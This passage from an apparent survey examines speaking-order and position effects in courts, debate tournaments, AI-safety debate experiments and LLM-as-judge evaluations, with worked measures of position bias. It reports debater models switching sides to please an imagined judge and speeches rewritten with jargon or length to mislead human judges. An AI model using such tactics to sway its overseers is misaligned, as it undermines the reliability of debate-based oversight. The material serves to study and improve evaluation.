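The last position also did not always lead people away from the truth. The researchers calculated that the evidence in the first experiment's version of the case made guilt more than 99.9% likely. By that standard, participants who heard the defence evidence last were less likely to reach the right verdict. Engel and colleagues recommend giving the defendant the last word because they consider false convictions much worse than false acquittals, not because it would make verdicts more accurate.

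A 1962 study by Chester Insko comes closer to separating the effect of rebuttal from the effect of speaking last. Insko gave mock jurors a statement from each side, and varied whether a statement covered only its own case or also discussed and dismissed the evidence against it. Engel and colleagues report that when only one statement dealt with the opposing evidence, that statement had the advantage, whether it came first or second. This suggests that rebutting the other side can matter more than speaking last, and that an opening speaker who can anticipate objections may gain some of the benefit of having heard them. The statements were fixed in advance, though, so the study didn't test how well real speakers anticipate objections.

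### Speaking positions in competitive debating

Debaters at tournaments reply to one another, and many have strong opinions about when to speak. In Public Forum, an American school format, the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side of the motion or a place in the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2017). Caspar Arbeeny, of Case Western Reserve University, advises debaters almost always to speak second, partly because the second team gets more time to prepare, for example while its own first speaker reads out the team's case. This advantage comes from preparation and hindsight, not from the judge's memory.

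Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012) calls the belief that the second team has all the power "only about half true". Hindsight helps the second team choose what to emphasise in the final speech, but the first team also has advantages.

Reliable win rates by speaking position are harder to find than advice. HHIV 2021's *Motion Statistics* cover a tournament in British Parliamentary format, where four teams compete in each debate, two on each side. The best team earns three points and the worst none, so the average is 1.5. These are the results for two motions, each with 26 debates:

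| Team, in order of first speech | Motion on media funding | Motion on anonymous judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opening government | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| Opening opposition | 1.38 | 1.81 |
| Closing government | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| Closing opposition | 1.54 | 1.88 |

Closing opposition, which speaks last, scored above average on both motions. On the second, however, both opposition teams did well, so their side probably mattered more than when they spoke. Comparing closing opposition with opening opposition removes the effect of the side and leaves differences of only 0.16 and 0.07 points. With 26 debates, the standard error of such a difference between equally good teams is about 0.36 points, so these results can't show whether the last speaker has an advantage. If the true gap were 0.1 points, roughly 1,300 debates would be needed for the gap to be twice the standard error.

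A bigger dataset would help only if side and order varied separately. UNLV describes a dataset by Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer for studying side bias over twelve years of college Lincoln-Douglas debate. In that format the affirmative side both opens and closes, so its win rate combines the effects of defending the motion, speaking first and speaking last. Public Forum debates would be better because either side can speak second, but teams that choose to speak second may differ from teams that prefer to choose their side. Randomly assigning side and order would solve this, but the results would still combine the effects of hearing the opponent first, making claims the opponent can't answer, and being heard most recently. Sequential debates between AI systems, where Carro and colleagues found that the second debater won more than half the time, also combine these three effects.

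### Rules on final speeches

Courts and debating competitions have long had rules that determine who speaks last or limit what the last speaker can do.

American courts usually give the last word to the side with the burden of proof. In a federal criminal trial, the prosecution makes its closing argument, the defence responds and the prosecution replies. In *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, Kerzetski (2020) asked the committee responsible for the federal rules to abolish that final reply, and attached a 2000 article by the law professor John Mitchell. Mitchell explains that the reply is usually justified on the grounds that the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and should get a last chance to do so.

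Mitchell objects that the prosecution's heavy burden of proof is deliberate. The law accepts that some guilty people will go free in order to protect the innocent, so it makes little sense to compensate the prosecution for that burden. If the last word makes conviction easier, it partly undoes the protection. He also describes exceptions in which the defence spoke last. Florida at that time gave the last argument to defendants who presented no evidence except their own testimony. In California, the defence spoke last when a jury was choosing the penalty, because neither side had the burden of proof at that stage.

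Another argument for the prosecution's reply is that a convicted defendant can appeal over misconduct in it. If the defence closed with something improper and won an acquittal, the prosecution would have no remedy. Giving the last word to the side whose misconduct can still be corrected is a sensible way to handle untested claims. However, an appeal is a poor substitute for an immediate reply and may not catch a claim that was merely misleading.

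Germany gives the last word to the defendant. If the prosecution responds to the defence lawyer's closing argument, the lawyer may speak again, and Engel and colleagues note that the defence can then introduce new evidence. The rule reliably gives the benefit of the final speech to the defence but does little to reduce that benefit.

Many debating formats instead forbid new arguments in the final speech. The rule is meant to prevent claims that the other side has no chance to answer, but it doesn't remove the closing speaker's advantage of hindsight or any recency effect. Enforcing it also depends on the judge ignoring an argument they have already heard.

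Deciding what counts as new is difficult because a closing speaker has to be able to answer the opponent's latest points, and a good answer often needs a new fact. In the lake debate, the observation that chilled liquids usually sink answers the cold-air explanation, and the claim about the wind answers the density explanation. Both are new facts, so a rule that allows new facts in reply allows both, and a rule that forbids them also excludes the one that would have corrected the judge.

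If the last speaker raises a new fact, a short extra reply limited to that fact would let the opponent answer it. The reply could also contain a false claim, but the narrow limit leaves less room for one, especially if the opponent has to point to something the judge can check.

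## Which speaker judges favour in debate experiments

In debate experiments, language model judges have tended to favour the side that speaks last, while human judges in a 2026 experiment were right far more often when the correct side spoke first. However, the experiments varied different things, and in some of them another factor changed along with speaking order and could explain the result.

### Closing speakers in online debates

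The best evidence that language models favour the closing side comes from debates between people. Liu, Liu and He had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates from debate.org, a website where two members argued and others voted for a winner. They used only debates of three to five rounds, and counted a side as the winner only if it led by more than two votes.

The closing side won 67.5% of 6,058 debates on this site. But the speaking order was not random. One member posted an opening speech as a challenge and another chose to accept it, so the debaters who closed may often have picked opponents they expected to beat.

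Liu, Liu and He therefore drew a balanced sample of 1,300 debates. Pro, the side supporting the motion, closed half of them and won half of those, and the same was true of Con, the side opposing it. According to the voters, then, the closing side won exactly half the time. In this test Pro also kept the same label and the same place in the list of possible answers, so a preference for either would help Pro equally whether it opened or closed. These are the verdicts with Pro labelled A and Con labelled B:

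| Judge | Side that closed | Verdicts for Pro | Verdicts for Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pro | 389 | 253 |
| GPT-3.5 | Con | 215 | 427 |
| GPT-4 | Pro | 359 | 291 |
| GPT-4 | Con | 293 | 356 |

GPT-3.5 chose the closing side in 64% of its verdicts and GPT-4 in 55%. These rates ranged from 63% to 67% for GPT-3.5 and from 53% to 55% for GPT-4 across the four pairs of labels tested. GPT-4 also favoured the closing side in a balanced set of 52 much longer debates from another collection, but that is too few debates to measure the effect well.

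A strong label preference can make the closing effect hard to see. When Pro was called "1" and Con "−1", GPT-3.5 chose Con by 409 to 238 when Pro closed and by 575 to 70 when Con closed. Closing raised Pro's share of the verdicts from 11% to 37%, but Pro still lost most of the debates.

Balancing the sample doesn't completely solve the problem of debaters choosing their opponents. Suppose the voters named the wrong winner in 5% of debates, regardless of who closed. Closing debaters would then have to deserve to win about 69% of debates to reach their 67.5% win rate in the full data. Sampling equal numbers of wins and losses would give extra weight to the debates they lost by mistake, so they would deserve to win about 54% of the balanced sample, and a perfect judge would look slightly biased towards them.

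That is about as large as GPT-4's whole preference. The difference between the two models is harder to explain this way, since both judged the same debates. GPT-3.5 chose the closing side about 9 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did and agreed with the voters less often overall, so at least part of its preference was probably a bias.

Even then, the experiment can't separate the effects of hindsight, unanswered claims and recency, the three advantages of speaking last. Both models are also several generations old, and the effect was already much smaller in the newer one.

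### Exchanging the answers in a finished debate

Khan and colleagues removed the first two of those advantages by having debaters write each round simultaneously. They then showed judges the same arguments with answers A and B swapped.

On 47 questions about short stories, the arrangement had little effect on the accuracy of human judges who had read a debate. It affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy the most, while GPT-4-Turbo's varied about as little as the humans' did. With so few questions, a difference of several percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the results don't rule out position bias in human judges.

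People were more sensitive to position when they saw the question and the two answers without any arguments. They hadn't read the story either, so many must have been guessing, and a habit of guessing the first or second option can then decide the answer. Position probably matters most when the judge has little other information.

That explains reversals only when the judge is nearly undecided, but GPT-4-Turbo could also go from almost certain of one answer to almost certain of the other when the same arguments were rearranged. The researchers expected its confidence to be close to 50% when it reversed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in these cases than when the verdict stayed the same, but in a quarter of the reversals it was more than 98%.

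Position didn't necessarily have an enormous effect on those verdicts, because GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in general and a stated probability of 98% could come from a fairly weak preference. Still, a developer can't find the unreliable verdicts just by looking for low confidence.

Khan and colleagues wanted to take these probabilities from the base version of GPT-4, before it was trained to be an assistant, because its confidence was likely to be better calibrated. They couldn't, because it always chose A. Swapping the answers changed both their letters and their positions, so it isn't clear whether the model favoured the letter or the position.

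### Second speakers in sequential debates

In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order in debates where language models actually took turns. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a student taking an online exam should search for the answers. Each debater spoke three times, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

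Every pair of models debated 290 times, with each model opening once on every question. Each model therefore spoke second in exactly half the debates, so a stronger model couldn't make the second position look better. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 debates in each pairing, and would seldom win more than 162 (56%) by chance.

The second debater did better than that in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the estimate still favoured the second debater. GPT-o3 won 76% of those debates, so perhaps fewer of them were close enough for speaking order to change the result.

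Like the closing debaters on debate.org, the second speaker had all three advantages. Its speeches also always appeared below the other side's, and the judge's instructions named it second. A position bias towards the second debater could have produced the same pattern, even if the judge gave no weight to rebuttals.

How the debaters got their sides may matter even more. Before each debate, the researchers described the judge to the opening debater as someone whose views conflicted with that model's own, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often abandoned their own view for the one this imaginary judge would like, and the second debater had to defend the other side. But the real judge never played this character and was told to be objective.

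In the exam example, the opening debater might hear that the judge admires people who bend the rules, and decide to argue for searching for the answers. The second debater would then argue against cheating to a judge that probably already disapproves of it. Letting the other model open the next debate doesn't necessarily help, because it may make the same choice. Each model would then argue both sides, but the second speaker would always have the easier side.

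The judge's own opinion seems to have strongly influenced its verdicts. On average, it gave the same answer in 86% of the 12 sequential debates on each question. The researchers also found that models in simultaneous debates were more persuasive when defending what they had believed beforehand, which would help a second debater left with the more widely held view.

This could easily be large enough to matter. If the side left for the second speaker won 60% of the time regardless of order, the second speaker would win about 174 of 290 debates. That is well beyond chance, even though order had no effect. Assigning the sides at random would remove the problem. It could also help to compare the existing debates in which the opening debater kept its own view with those in which it switched.

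### How average accuracy hides a last-word advantage

In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which Alice spoke before Bob. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and the researchers concluded that Bob's potential advantage from speaking second was unimportant.

Average accuracy is a poor test of that advantage, though. Extra influence for Bob makes the judge more accurate when Bob defends the correct answer and less accurate when Alice does. If each defends the correct answer half the time, the two effects largely cancel out.

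For example, suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time (odds of three to one) if order had no effect, and that speaking last multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.65. The judge would then be right 83% of the time when the correct side spoke last and 65% of the time when it spoke first. The gap is about 19 percentage points, but average accuracy would fall by only about one point, to 74%.

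The experiment was probably too small to detect such a small fall. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, or 1,152 in total. Even if the comparison used all of them, the standard error for each format would be about 1.3 percentage points at an accuracy of around 75%.

The average also includes any benefit of hearing a reply. If Bob's rebuttals helped the judge notice Alice's mistakes, accuracy might rise even if Bob won too many of the debates in which Alice was right. It would be more useful to know how often Bob won, or how accurate the judge was when Alice was right and when Bob was right.

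Another result in the same paper shows that this kind of cancellation is possible. Many judges had a position bias, and it was stronger in debates than in the other formats, yet judging in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy.

There is some reason to think the last word had little effect in these debates. Cutting them from three rounds to one removes all the rebuttals, and that didn't change accuracy significantly either. If the judges paid little attention to rebuttals in general, the final one may not have had much influence on them. But this result is also an average, so it could hide rebuttals that helped the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others.

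The findings of Kenton's group and Carro's group need not conflict. Kenton's group counted correct verdicts, while Carro's group counted wins for the second speaker on questions with no agreed answer. A judge that favoured the second speaker in both experiments could produce both results.

### People judging detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect in the other direction. The Brown University researchers used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants read a debate without seeing the story, then decided which side was accusing the right person.

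Each debate had six speeches. Both sides described the events, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other, with the same side going first at every stage. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by adding technical jargon or extra length. The study's main purpose was to test these tricks, which shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

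The final analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct answer. The difference associated with speaking order was much larger than the effect of the tricks:

| Debates | Correct when the culprit's accuser spoke first | Correct when the culprit's accuser spoke second | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% of 179 people | 41% of 190 people | 21.5 points (11.6 to 31.5) |
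| Without tricks | 75% of 32 people | 32% of 40 people | 42.5 points (21.6 to 63.4) |

Participants also chose the side using a trick 67% of the time when it spoke first, compared with 50% when it spoke second. This is the same preference for the first speaker among mostly the same people, counted in another way, so it is not independent confirmation.

The experiment's weakness is that each story had only one speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in every debate about *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and second in every debate about *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. The researchers argue that "positional effects can be estimated without confounding" because the correct side spoke first in half of the stories. That would be true if the two pairs of stories were equally difficult, but the design doesn't ensure that they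 were.

The results for each story show how much this could matter. The participant figures cover only those who explained their choices in writing. The next column adds up the verdicts of six language models that the researchers used to screen the debates. The last column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes for the two suspects on a website where readers had voted on the full stories.

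| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Participants correct | Model judges correct | Website readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 51% | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 34% | 53% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 56% | 58% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 71% | 86% |

Participants were 22 points more accurate on the trophy story than on the briefcase story, although the speaking order was the same in both. A difference between stories can therefore be as large as the entire reported effect of order. If order had no effect and the stories varied in difficulty, the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first would be the two easiest one time in six by chance. The reported significance level, below 0.001, is based on 369 people, but the test of order is closer to a comparison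 of four stories.

The stories also depended on different kinds of evidence. The thief in *The Diamond Necklace* wore heels that left marks in thick carpet, and participants who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for those who didn't. Across all four stories, 56 people gave physical evidence as their main reason, and 53 of them had read one of the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. The physical evidence, rather than the speaking order, could have made the difference.

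However, the website votes show no sign that the second pair of stories was harder. Readers of the full stories chose the culprit about as often in the second pair as in the first, and the model judges did better on the second pair, with 63% of verdicts correct against 43% on the first. This makes a real first-speaker advantage among people more plausible.

Neither comparison is conclusive. The website's readers had the whole story, while participants had only what two debaters chose to mention, and an easy mystery can become a hard debate if the debaters leave out an important clue. The models might do better on the second pair because they favour second speakers, in which case their accuracy is a bad measure of difficulty. The researchers also rejected any manipulated debate that didn't move at least one of these models towards the side using the trick, so the models' verdicts partly determined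 which debates participants saw.

### Why the direction differs

One reason is that the later speaker had different opportunities in each experiment:

| Experiment | Could the later side read the other's latest speech? | Could the later side make new points that went unanswered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and He | Yes | Yes | Models favoured the closing side |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A model favoured the second side |
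| Khan and colleagues | No | No more than the other side | Small effect on people, larger on weaker models |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | No | Hardly | People favoured the first side |

In the detective debates, the models wrote their rebuttals from a fixed plan of the opposing case, without using the opponent's actual words. Both sides knew equally well what they had to answer, so the second speaker gained nothing from hindsight. The rebuttals also couldn't introduce new evidence, so the last speaker could say little that the other side might have wanted to challenge. Without these advantages to speaking last, even a modest benefit of speaking first could lead judges to favour the first speaker.

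The first speaker may well have had such a benefit. Participants started out knowing nothing about the case, so the first speech gave them their initial picture of what had happened, and the second had to change it. The debates were short, at roughly 600 to 800 words, and participants gave one verdict at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts primacy under roughly those conditions.

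Research from September 2026 found that early speakers also sway the group's answer in multi-agent debate, where several language models discuss a question and settle on an answer among themselves, with no outside judge. This differs from persuading a judge because the later speakers also decide the answer. If they adopt an early answer, they may go on to argue for it, and the next model then receives it from two sources. Early speakers can therefore have an advantage in a group even if the last speaker has one before a judge.

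In the detective debates, people and models favoured different speakers, even though they judged the same texts in the same order. People chose the side that spoke first 61% of the time, while the six models chose the side that spoke second 60% of the time. A story that was easy or hard for everyone couldn't explain this disagreement, but the disagreement could arise if people and models found different kinds of evidence convincing.

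Swapping the two speeches at each stage would be a fairly easy way to test which explanation is right, since the speeches follow a fixed plan and would need little or no rewriting. If people and models each still preferred the same suspects as before, their disagreement would be about the evidence. If their preferences moved with the speaking order, that would show that people favour the first speaker in these debates and models favour the second.

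## How to measure position bias and tell it from noise

A swap test shows how often the winner changes when two answers switch positions, and which position benefits when it does. Most published measures capture only one of these, and some also include inconsistency unrelated to position.

### Four outcomes of a swap test

Suppose a judge compares the two lake answers once in each order and must pick a winner each time. Either the same answer wins both times, or the same slot wins both times and the winning answer flips. The table shows the expected results, over many such pairs of comparisons, for four hypothetical judges that make each decision independently.

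| Judge | Correct answer wins twice | Wrong answer wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Flip rate | First-position pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Unreliable but unbiased | 49% | 9% | 21% | 21% | 42% | 50% |
| Mildly biased | 54% | 4% | 36% | 6% | 42% | 65% |

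Suppose an unbiased judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time wherever it appears, while a mildly biased judge picks it 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Both judges change their verdict on 42% of pairs when the order is swapped, so they can't be told apart by how often they flip. But the unbiased judge's flips are split evenly between picking the first answer both times and picking the second both times, while the biased judge's favour the first by six to one.

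The first-position pick rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. It shows the direction of a bias only if each answer appears equally often in both slots. If the better answers tend to come first, even a perfect judge will pick the first slot more than half the time. A bias towards the first slot on some questions can also cancel out a bias towards the second on others. Easy questions pull the rate towards 50%. A judge that follows the content on nine pairs in ten, and always picks the first answer on the tenth, has a pick rate of only 55%.

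Order consistency is the share of pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. In a forced choice, it equals 100% minus the flip rate. It doesn't measure accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference verdicts in the JudgeBench benchmark. Verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped agreed with the reference on 60–69% of pairs, so the judges were often consistently wrong. On pairs where the verdict flipped, the verdict from the first order agreed with the reference 47–51% of the time. A judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracies in the two orders must add up to 100% on those pairs.

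Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, measured consistency alongside two further quantities, preference fairness and repetition stability. Preference fairness runs from −1, when the first slot wins every time, to +1, when the second does. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the shares of pairs on which the first and second slot win twice, the raw score is

*F*₂ × *F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂) − *F*₁ × *F*₁/(*F*₁ + *F*₂)

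The two terms combine to (*F*₂² − *F*₁²)/(*F*₁ + *F*₂), which simplifies to *F*₂ − *F*₁. In a forced-choice test that uses both orders, the first-position pick rate is 50% plus half of *F*₁ − *F*₂, so fairness and the pick rate can each be calculated from the other. The mildly biased judge in the table has a fairness of −0.30 and a pick rate of 65%.

A judge that never flips and one that guesses can both have a fairness score of zero, so readers need the flip rate to interpret it. They also need the fairness score to interpret the flip rate, because judges that flip equally often can differ in how strongly they favor one slot. On MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories, Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a consistency of 0.70, but their fairness scores were 0.22 and 0.06. If every verdict named a winner, these scores imply that Claude chose the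 second slot in both orders on 26% of pairs and the first slot in both orders on 4%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the split was 18% and 12%.

### Comparing swaps with reruns

Repetition stability measures how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it receives the identical prompt several times. It measures noise but can't detect position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer scores a perfect 1. The scale is easy to misread because with three trials per question, as Shi and colleagues used, a judge that guesses between two options scores 0.75 on average.

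With three trials, the chance that two identical calls disagree is twice the amount by which stability falls short of 1. If the trials split two to one, the most common verdict has a share of two thirds, which is one third short of 1, and two of the three possible pairs of calls disagree. A stability of 0.95 therefore means that about 10% of reruns change the verdict, and 0.85, which most of the capable judges in the study exceeded, means about 30%.

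This rerun disagreement rate can be compared directly with the flip rate because both come from comparing two calls. Suppose that, on a given pair, a judge picks the correct answer with probability *x* when it comes first and *y* when it comes second. The chance of a flip is *x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*. Two identical calls disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*) when the correct answer comes first and 2*y*(1 − *y*) when it comes second. Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the chance of a flip leaves exactly (*x* − *y*)².

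So the flip rate exceeds the rerun disagreement rate by the average squared change that swapping causes in the probability of a given verdict. Because the changes are squared, opposite biases on different pairs can't cancel out, and the excess is zero only if swapping makes no difference on any pair. The excess distinguishes the two judges that both flip on 42% of pairs. The unbiased judge also disagrees with itself on 42% of reruns, so its excess is zero. The biased judge disagrees with itself on 33% of reruns, so its excess is 0.09, the square of the 0.30 gap between its two accuracies.

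Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran both tests. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, which the researchers had held to similar lengths. These are the forced-choice results when the summaries came before the article, with the reruns covering 50 of the articles:

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a rerun | Flip rate after a swap | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice |
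|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o-mini hardly ever changed its verdict on a rerun, so noise explains almost none of its flips. For GPT-OSS-120b, noise alone would produce more than half of its flips. The remaining 9 percentage points suggest that the swap affected individual pairs, but in no consistent direction. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b showed a clear bias toward the first slot, although its flip rate barely changed. It flipped on 25% of pairs, with the first slot winning in both orders on 19% and the second on 6%.

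A judge that gives consistent verdicts on reruns may still change them when the prompt changes slightly. Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they offered the judge a tie. In the layout shown above, GPT-4o-mini changed its choice in 24% of the comparisons where it picked a winner under both prompts. Swapping the order also changes the prompt, so some of the excess flips may come from this general sensitivity. The direction of the flips is a useful check, because there is no obvious reason why general sensitivity would favour one slot.

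Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero, but this doesn't fully eliminate noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and benchmark.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" for the share of 50 repeated trials that go against the majority verdict, rather than for the result of a swap test. This rate averaged 13.6%. Because the protocol randomized the order of the answers between trials, the figure may include position effects as well as noise.

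### Flip rates above 50%

Many studies report a flip rate without reruns. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) work out what two extreme kinds of judge would do, and use this to show that a high enough flip rate alone can rule out simple noise.

The first kind cares only about content. It has a stable preference for one answer and picks that answer with probability *p* each time, whatever the order. A flip happens if it picks its preferred answer the first time and the other one the second time, or the reverse. Each has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the flip rate is

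2*p*(1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is 0.5, so the average over pairs with different values of *p* can't exceed 50% either.

The second kind ignores content and picks the first slot with probability *q*. The winner flips whenever the judge picks the same slot twice, which has probability *q*² for the first slot and (1 − *q*)² for the second. The flip rate is therefore

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

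This is smallest when *q* is 0.5, so it never falls below 50%.

Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four families of open models. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, far above the ceiling for noise. Setting the second formula equal to 0.788 gives a *q* of about 0.88 or 0.12, and the judges as a group favoured the first slot, which points to 0.88. Yi 1.5 flipped on 53.4%, for a *q* of about 0.63. This is weaker evidence against noise, because the standard error with 1,164 pairs per judge is about 1.5 percentage points, and it would be larger after accounting for several pairs sharing each question.

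Llama 3.1 flipped on 47.3% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Awuni and colleagues say that rates like these can't distinguish noise from a milder position bias. They are right if the flip rate is the only evidence, as the two judges at 42% in the first table show. A biased judge's flip rate falls below 50% once content influences its verdicts enough.

However, the study also reports that the four judges had a first-position pick rate of 77.8%. In a forced choice, this rate can't exceed 50% plus half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only if every flip favours the first slot. The judges' average flip rate was 55.4%, so the limit was 77.7%. About 3% of verdicts were ties, which makes the comparison slightly inexact, but nearly all the flips must have favoured the first slot. Llama and Qwen were therefore biased too. Yi's pick rate was probably nearer 77% than 63%, because the formula for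 *q* assumes that Yi ignored content altogether.

### Position bias and the pull of the correct answer

Most judges respond to both content and position, so it is useful to have a model with a number for each. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, three to one is about 1.1, and one to three is about −1.1. The log-odds that the judge picks the correct answer are

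*d* + *b* when the correct answer comes first

*d* − *b* when the correct answer comes second

Here *d* is the judge's preference for the correct answer and *b* is the position bias, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. *d* is half the sum of the two log-odds, and *b* is half their difference. The mildly biased judge's 90% and 60% are log-odds of 2.20 and 0.41, so *d* is 1.30 and *b* is 0.90. Without bias, the judge would favour the correct answer by odds of 3.7 to one. Coming first multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.4, and coming second divides them by the same factor.

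The value of *b* also predicts that this judge would pick the first answer 71% of the time when neither answer is better (*d* = 0). *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the first slot's share of picks minus the second's, which equals tanh(*b*/2), or 0.42 here.

The two formulas in *Who Judges Matters* are the special cases in which *b* or *d* is zero. When neither is zero, the chance of a flip on a given pair exceeds 50% exactly when *b* is larger than *d* in absolute value. In that case, whichever answer is in the favored slot is more likely to win.

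*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces its version of this idea to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver on order effects in paired comparisons, and gives each judge its own *b*. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that judging a pair in both orders is enough to recover the two quantities from the judge's probabilities.

A researcher doesn't necessarily need both orders for every pair. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. If each candidate has a single quality score, the quality differences cancel around the circle, and the three log-odds in favour of the first candidate add up to 3*b*. Cai and colleagues give a general condition for when this kind of calculation works. Unlike a direct swap, the calculation assumes that a candidate's score is the same against every opponent.

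The model with *d* and *b* fits any single pair exactly, because any two log-odds can be written as a sum and a difference. It can be wrong only when one value of *b* covers many pairs. It then assumes that the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question, and that the judge's verdicts are independent once *d* and *b* are fixed. Separate calls to a language model should roughly satisfy the independence assumption. The assumption of constant bias is more doubtful, since Shi and colleagues found that some judges favoured different slots on different tasks.

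Another problem is that estimates of *b* from overall accuracy are too small whenever the pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose a judge's *b* is always 1, and *d* is 0 on half the pairs and 4 on the rest. Overall, the judge would be right 86% of the time when the correct answer came first and 61% when it came second. Those two figures give a *b* of only 0.69 and a *d* of 1.14, although the true average *d* is 2.

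Leaving the position term *b* out of the model can make a biased judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. When Liu and colleagues added the term, their estimate of how strongly Llama-4-Scout responded to differences in quality rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

In an ordinary swap, *b* also includes any preference the judge has for a label. The model applies only to finished texts, because writing new speeches for the other order may also change *d*.

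### When the judge can call a tie

A forced choice doesn't show how often a judge sees no difference between the answers. If a judge picks the density answer 60% of the time, it might slightly prefer that answer, or it might usually consider the two equal and pick one because it has to. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced-choice results are compatible with any share of ties, from none to nearly all.

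Offering a tie adds two outcomes to the swap test. The judge can answer "Equal" in both orders, or in only one. Across their four judges and two layouts, Zarei and colleagues found forced-choice flip rates from 24% to 53%, then repeated the comparisons with an "Equal" option. These are the results for GPT-5-mini when the article came before the summaries:

| Outcome | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
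|---|---|---|
| Same summary won twice | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Same slot won twice | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| "Equal" in one order only | – | 26.4% |
| "Equal" in both orders | – | 12.6% |

A paper could report any of three flip rates as the effect of allowing ties, depending on how it defines a flip. If a flip means naming two different winners, the rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. If any change of verdict counts, it rose to 39.2%. Among only the pairs on which the judge named a winner both times, it was 20.9%. Across the eight combinations of judge and layout, naming two different winners became less common in seven, while changes of any kind became more common in six.

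A change between a winner and a tie is usually less serious than a complete reversal. If a ranking gives each side half a point for a tie, this change moves half a point instead of a whole one. But it still means the verdict depended on the order, or that the judge was inconsistent.

A tie option can affect a judge that rarely uses it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet when the option was added, its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% and the first slot's share of its verdicts rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. Flip rates from prompts with and without a tie option are therefore not directly comparable, even when ties are rare.

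A judge could also achieve perfect consistency by calling every pair equal. Zarei and colleagues got the fewest changes of verdict by having judges analyse each summary first, then compare the pair on four separate criteria with "Equal" allowed. These judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%. Any report of a flip rate from a test that allows ties should also give the share of comparisons that produced a consistent winner.

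## How strongly language-model judges favour one position

Early studies of language models as judges found large position effects. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 80 questions twice, then showed judges each pair of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the verdicts conflicted, both judges usually favoured the first answer. The same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions with ChatGPT as the judge, provided Vicuna's answers were in the favourable position.

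Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover far more judges, and their flip rates range from about 2% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the judges were comparing, so the same judge can look nearly unbiased in one study and decide mostly by position in another.

### Chat answers and questions with a right answer

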